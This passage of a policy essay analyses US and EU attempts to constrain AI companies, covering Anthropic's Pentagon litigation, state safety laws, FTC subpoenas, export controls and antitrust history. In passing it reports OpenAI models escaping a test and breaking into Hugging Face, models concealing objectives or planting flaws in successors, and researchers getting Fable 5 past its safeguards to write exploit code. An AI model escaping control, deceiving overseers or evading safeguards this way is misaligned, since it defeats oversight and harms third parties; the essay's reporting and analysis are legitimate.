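On March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the measures. Her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about control over its operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

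Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, without a trial. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

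Much of the evidence about officials' motives came from their own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's formal justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

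The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also argued that officials who wanted to punish criticism would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statement. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, reasoning that officials who really feared sabotage would not have been trying to sign a new contract with the company.

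Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that many of its other software suppliers could try the same thing.

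Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The case in Washington

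The other suit concerned only a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. By law, these disputes go directly to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says lawmakers had in mind firms such as the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had never used Section 4713 before.

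On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But suspending the designation would have forced the military to keep "an unwanted vendor" during an armed conflict, and they thought this outweighed the financial risk to one company. They put off deciding whether the designation was legal.

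At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Katsas held that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating the product. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in their view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

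The majority also accepted Hegseth's claim that no milder measure would be enough. The Pentagon could have reviewed its uses of Claude one by one, but Katsas thought it reasonable to end them all at once and avoid the delay and uncertainty. He held that Anthropic's chance to object after the designation satisfied due process because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. He rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic throughout the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety and had removed it only over the contract, according to the National Law Review (2026).

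Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. A ban on carrying "guns, knives and other objects" onto a plane does not cover novels, and on her reading, a statute about sabotage and malicious additions does not cover restrictions that a supplier openly writes into its contract. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced terms officials disliked.

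Her worry is serious. The National Law Review points out that a company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or send out software updates, could now count as a supply chain risk. The law also requires that a designation be necessary for national security and that milder measures be unavailable. But if judges defer to the Pentagon on both conditions, as the majority largely did, an honest supplier has little protection.

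The table sets out the main differences between the laws.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (California) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final catch-all in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to Henderson |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

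The wording explains why the courts split over the designations, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. The wording doesn't explain their split over free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while Katsas found no causal link.

Part of the explanation is that Lin was also judging the two social media posts. A contract dispute is a believable reason for removing Claude from military systems, but a poor one for ordering the housing finance agency to drop Claude or forbidding an engine maker to use it on civilian work. But the majority's finding of no link at all is hard to accept, because Michael's complaint about the press appeared in the memo supporting the formal designations.

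In September, before the Washington ruling, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had no power over the Section 4713 designation. Together, the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not to interfere with contractors' other work. Lin's ruling also protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban.

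On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA. On November 18, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction has been on hold since the spring because both sides asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

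### The rivals who took the work

The Pentagon could buy from other AI companies during the litigation. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements of up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025, and xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work shortly before Anthropic's deadline.

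OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems within hours of Hegseth's post. It too accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published terms defined these limits largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI also kept control of the safeguards around its models and ran them only in the cloud. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater".

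OpenAI's customers also objected, and their boycott lifted Claude above ChatGPT in the App Store. During the boycott, in early March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a contract clause prohibiting intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott therefore probably influenced the replacement contract more than either lawsuit did, although the clause leaves room for argument about what counts as intentional. Google reached an agreement for classified work in April, also on the lawful-use standard.

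A supplier's limit restricts a buyer only if every adequate supplier insists on it. If four companies each had an even chance of refusing some use, and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in 16. In practice, their decisions aren't independent, because each knows that if it refuses, a rival will probably take the work, so refusing costs money and achieves little. In the race models, a company faces the same problem when it is the only careful one.

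Competition let the Pentagon avoid one seller's limits, but only slowly and in part. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that switching was difficult. By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model, while White House officials were discussing other ways to work with the company on it. Rivals could match Claude for many tasks, but none seemed to have a substitute for Mythos yet.

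### Anthropic's other customers

Losing the Pentagon's own contract would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much, so nearly all of the government's leverage came from its power over other companies.

The market spread that pressure. Suppose a contractor earns $50 million a year from military work and would lose $2 million by replacing Claude. If it sees even a 5 percent chance of losing the military work by keeping Claude, its expected loss is $2.5 million, so it switches, whether or not it agrees with Hegseth or believes his order is legal.

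Some firms did this in the four weeks before Lin's injunction. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying, and law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with it. One partner with a contract worth millions replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons.

Individual users moved toward Anthropic instead. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit cited Amodei's message telling employees that the public saw them "as the heroes", and an article suggesting that walking away from $200 million might have been excellent marketing. By September, the court's majority could cite reports that Anthropic was worth more than $900 billion. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic also rose between June and October.

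The evidence does not show that customers saved Anthropic. Lin gave the company's later growth little weight as evidence because most of it came after she had blocked the measures. The users who rewarded Anthropic could choose any chatbot, while the contractors were choosing between Claude and their largest customer. Nobody knows how many contractors would have left if the boycott order had stayed in force.

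Rival companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former military leaders, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute also filed in support. So did technology trade associations, which warned that the government could treat any of their members the same way.

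### What the lawsuits added

None of these supporters could make the government explain Anthropic's designation. Anthropic first saw the reasons on March 19, ten days after it sued, when the Pentagon had to file them in court. The lawsuit brought out Michael's memo and the emails showing that the negotiations had been polite. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could switch off Claude during a battle, but only after the company had answered it with sworn evidence.

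The California court also freed other customers to stay with Anthropic, which no customer could have done. Once contractors knew that the Pentagon could not enforce Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, they could again choose a model on its merits. Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic filed suit, which is fast for a court, but OpenAI had its deal on the day of the ban.

The suits did not keep the two limits in place. Anthropic never asked either court to make the Pentagon accept them, and Lin repeatedly noted that the department could choose another supplier. She protected the company's freedom to refuse and to explain its refusal in public. The Washington court left the Section 4713 designation in force throughout, including the months before it decided whether the designation was legal.

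### Who should set limits on military use

The government's main argument is about democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and Anthropic's limits might have covered operations that Congress had authorized and funded. Seth Lazar objected on similar grounds when Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps would work. The argument holds even if Anthropic was right about surveillance, because another company might use the same power to withhold its model from a war that its owner opposed for business reasons.

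Another, more practical argument against the limits is that phrases such as "mass surveillance" have no agreed definition, and a commander cannot wait for lawyers to settle one. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A mission that relied on five companies' models might have to follow five sets of rules.

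Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, gave the best short version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

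These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that it could. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. These reasons don't justify penalizing Anthropic's business with other customers. They also don't fully answer its concern about surveillance, because under an "all lawful uses" clause the executive branch usually decides what is lawful, often in secret. Voters can't punish officials for a program they have never heard of, and since *Clapper v. Amnesty International* people who merely suspect that the government is watching them have struggled to establish standing in federal court.

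That gap is the best argument for letting an unelected supplier insist on limits. But such limits protect the public only as long as the supplier has the contract and chooses to enforce them. After February, Americans worried about military AI surveillance had to rely on existing law and on whatever OpenAI and the other suppliers had negotiated. They almost certainly could not enforce those agreements themselves, because only the companies and the Pentagon are parties to them.

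## Legislatures and regulators

Congress could have settled much of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon by passing a law on the military's use of AI for surveillance. The law would have applied to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, so no rival could have won the contract by accepting looser terms. Voters could also have voted out the legislators who wrote it.

### What a legislature can do

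A legislature can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, and it can require them of every company at once, so that no company falls behind its competitors by being careful.

Legislatures also decide who may sue. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Judges now decide case by case whether they are products. Congress can't override the federal standing test, but that test doesn't bind state courts. Congress can also take claims away, as it did when it ended a wiretapping case brought by AT&T's customers.

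Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses without filing a lawsuit, and they can ask about conduct that is alarming but legal. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a House subpoena. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, in a similar case. The majority party also normally controls subpoenas, so a committee run by the president's allies may never ask awkward questions.

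Finally, Congress sets agencies' budgets, and officials who want more money have to come and answer questions.

### Why Congress has passed so little

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law setting safety rules for frontier AI models. A bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing program and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part.

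Congress can act on AI when few people object. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 after a 409–2 vote in the House, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Platforms have to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

Public support for broader rules is strong. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and then the signature of a president who has resisted calls to slow AI down.

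Many AI companies want a national law that replaces the states' rules, but safety advocates would accept one only if it were strict. Each side would rather keep the current state laws than accept the federal law the other wants.

Industry money makes sponsoring a bill to regulate AI riskier. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress. Such a group can discourage many legislators by opposing only a few. For $15 million, it could spend $3 million against each of five sponsors in Congress, and the other 530 members would see the risk of sponsoring a similar bill.

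Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's aims may be better than other companies', but it too is paying to influence the people who are supposed to constrain it.

It is hard to say how many votes this money has changed. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body for advanced AI in September 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and Congress didn't adopt that proposal either.

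### State laws, and attempts to override them

States have moved faster. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both laws require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials.

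| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |

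SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which makes its voluntary pledges enforceable. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require it to report the break-in.

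The penalties are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue is $25 billion a year, or $1 million about every 21 minutes. The protection for whistleblowers may matter more. Employees who assess catastrophic risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general and sue if the company retaliates. That could help people like the two at OpenAI who warned executives about poor monitoring, if risk assessment was part of their jobs.

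Other states are adding independent checks. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon make frontier developers hire outside auditors, and that California will begin approving and overseeing organizations that verify AI risks.

Republicans in Washington have tried to stop state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with laws the administration disliked. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. Its best argument is that a company serving the whole country shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules, though this would be more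 persuasive if Congress offered its own set.

### What the FTC can demand

Regulators can also use laws that don't mention AI. The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Advertising safety tests that never took place would be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC doesn't have to wait until consumers are harmed.

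The law can protect people who never bought anything from a company. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an order against a website that sold the private phone records of people who were not its customers.

The FTC can collect information before it accuses anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide details of their investment deals. It used a power that requires no specific law enforcement purpose, according to Axios' *FTC opens inquiry into Big Tech AI investments* (2024).

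In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A month earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. After sending the subpoenas, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies, Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports.

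The FTC has more power to investigate companies than to punish them. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its quickest way of winning refunds for consumers. Most of its cases end in settlements in which the company agrees to change its behavior and faces fines if it doesn't. The agency generally has to keep the records it collects confidential, so the public may never see most of them.

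### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors who buy the shares can sue if the statement contains a serious falsehood or omission, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

Anthropic's S-1, which became public on October 26, 2026, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could plant flaws in its successors. It also said that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

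The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. Investors thus learned that the company's business depends on the pace its chief executive was asking the industry to slow.

Reuters reports in *Anthropic's IPO filings* that the company's seven founders would direct a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that Amodei has cited as an example of divided power.

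Securities law protects investors, so it mostly requires companies to disclose facts that affect the value of their shares. The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company voluntarily reported in a blog post that 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

Risk warnings also protect the company that issues them, since buyers who were warned about a danger have a harder time suing when it happens. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down to sound like a normal company. A developer that stays private doesn't have to publish such warnings.

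### Commissioners the president can fire

Anthropic also warned investors that its safety views could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). On the day the filing came out, the FTC confirmed that it had demanded testimony from the company's executives (UA.News, *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*). The investigation also covers OpenAI, and hacking incidents are a good reason to investigate. Still, an outsider can't easily rule out a political motive, and four months earlier the Supreme Court had removed the main legal protection against political interference.

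When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency five commissioners with seven-year terms. A president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". They sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld that limit.

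On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and that the president may dismiss subordinates who use such power. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the firings had left the FTC with two members, both Republicans. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists other agencies whose protection from such firings is now in doubt, including the SEC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Court may make an exception for the Federal Reserve.

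The FTC still has all its legal powers. But Madison thought that an office-holder also needs a motive to resist, and a commissioner who investigates one of the president's allies can now lose the job the next day. The president may never have to fire anyone, because commissioners can anticipate what would get them fired. Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

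One defense of the ruling is democratic accountability. Voters can blame a president for what the FTC does, while they could do little about a commissioner halfway through a seven-year term. A president who campaigned on restraining AI companies could also direct the agency to do so immediately. This defense is weakest when the president needs checking. If an AI company helped the White House spy on the president's critics, the FTC would probably not investigate.

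Congress can't restore the old protection by statute, because the Court based its ruling on the Constitution. But Congress can give enforcement powers to people the president can't fire, such as state attorneys general and private claimants.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The federal government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act when it wants to. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards and gave a few trusted cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

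On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

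The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks called the technique serious and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could spot the same flaws. The government did not restrict those models.

The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular export, and it had often done so to restrict chip sales to China. But the regulation it cited this time concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user who sends a prompt and gets a reply never receives the model itself, and that the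 department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein, however, finds the government's authority plausible, at least for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon.

No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in federal court on June 23 to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Had it continued, Legion could not have used the ordinary claim that an agency acted arbitrarily, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including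 its sections on judicial review, as the statute's text on govinfo shows. It could still have argued that the order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

The matter ended in talks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

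This was a more effective way to stop a product than any lawsuit against an AI company. It took a few hours, needed no proof in court, and would have protected even people who had never used Claude if the danger was real. But it also meant that one department could switch off a product used by hundreds of millions of people without publishing its reasons. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a similar episode in which the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

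Congress got some answers in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee reviewing his request to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told members no other department had reviewed the letter and none had needed to. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

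Another member asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, since a June executive order only invites developers to share new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". By his account, the letter to Anthropic put some pressure on other developers to take part in the voluntary program.

The hearing also showed that committees can do little just by asking. Four committee chairmen wrote to the bureau in October 2025, urging it to act on several high-risk technologies, but nine months later it still had not acted.

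### A regulator in Brussels

An American president cannot fire the officials who enforce the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $25 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $750 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

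Its first big investigations may concern the summer's hacks. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission's AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after taking advice from a scientific panel that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

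The companies' best defense is that the act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI mainly blamed an internal research model. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during tests but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That reading makes sense, because otherwise a company could keep its most dangerous models outside the law by never selling them. The Commission can also point to the act's requirement that providers of the most powerful models manage risks arising from their development. A European court may still have to decide the question.

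Like an American attorney general, the European Commission chooses its own cases. It is independent of the White House but exposed to American pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies, and he could respond to a large fine with tariffs.

### Who should do the regulating

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued in a newspaper column after the voluntary White House accord that product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies. She wants enforcers to use these laws immediately to hold executives accountable for the Hugging Face hack. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

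Her plan has the great advantage of not having to wait for Congress. Its weakness is that it relies on enforcement, and she thinks the Trump administration has "stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests" and that judges have become too lenient toward corporations. If she is right, the plan depends heavily on state attorneys general and juries. The FTC subpoenas that followed her column are some evidence that she was too pessimistic about federal regulators, though they have not yet led to a lawsuit.

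Ramzanali and Lenhart think the government's reliance on old laws is part of the problem. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. Applying export rules written for physical goods and technical know-how to a chatbot is a good example. They want Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection, since AI companies also depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores. The agency's specialists would know more than the FTC's generalists, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire its heads at will, so it would be no more independent than the FTC.

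In summer 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a different model, a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its member firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Altman and Musk praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

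An industry body could hire experts at industry salaries and change its rules quickly. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the SEC supervises and approves its work. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the decision. The advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC supervision. AI has no such statute or supervising agency, so a FINRA for AI would at first resemble the White House accord more than FINRA.

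Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes relying on one central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he argues that government rules would adapt too slowly and that a single regulator is a bad idea politically. One danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to protect the few powerful companies that it depends on for information and that its staff may hope to work for.

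Ball proposes that the government authorize and supervise several competing private overseers. A developer that chose to join one and met its safety standards would be protected from tort suits, which cover wrongs such as negligence, by people harmed when a customer misused the developer's models. Overseers would regulate the whole company instead of particular models, which change too fast for fixed thresholds. They could also pass safety information between rivals who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

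The risk is that developers will pick the most lenient overseer. Suppose legal protection is worth $100 million to a company, a strict overseer's requirements cost it $30 million, and a lax one's cost $5 million. The company gains $25 million by choosing the lax one. It would choose the strict one only if it thought there was more than a 25 percent chance that the government would shut the lax one down and cancel the protection.

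Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they work only if officials can tell a lax overseer from an efficient one. So the government would still need its own experts, and companies would have a reason to capture them.

Under Ball's plan, if a certified company's chatbot helped a customer plan a shooting, the victims' families probably could not sue the company for negligence, however strong their evidence. They would have to rely on an overseer that the company had chosen. Consumer protection law would still apply, so a state attorney general could sue.

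## How AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta were regulated

Nobody has tried most of these plans for AI yet, but governments have tried to restrain powerful technology companies for more than a century. The US government has sued AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Meta under antitrust law, in each case after rivals had spent years trying to compete.

The table gives the main dates. The last column shows the time from the lawsuit until an order or settlement took effect, or until the case ended without one.

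| Company and market | Lawsuit | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, telephone service | July 1913 | Written commitment, December 1913 | 5 months |
| AT&T, telephone equipment | January 1949 | Consent decree, January 1956 | 7 years |
| AT&T, long distance and equipment | November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982; breakup, January 1984 | 9 years |
| IBM, mainframe computers | January 1969 | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 13 years |
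| Microsoft, PC operating systems | May 1998 | Breakup order, June 2000, reversed June 2001; consent decree approved, November 2002 | 4 years 6 months |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Found liable, August 2024; remedies decided, September 2025, and in force, February 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Meta, social networks | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025; appeal pending | 4 years 11 months |

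### AT&T

AT&T's power came from its long-distance network. In the early 1900s, it bought many independent phone companies and refused to connect others to that network. Customers of an unconnected company might have excellent local service, but they could not call a relative in another state.

In December 1913, five months after the Justice Department sued, AT&T promised in a letter to the attorney general that it would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent phone companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without federal approval. These promises were the fastest result in the table and probably the weakest. Congress made phone mergers easier again in 1921, and by the 1930s AT&T owned about four-fifths of American telephones.

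In 1949, the Justice Department asked a court to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The 1956 consent decree left the two together but required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications.

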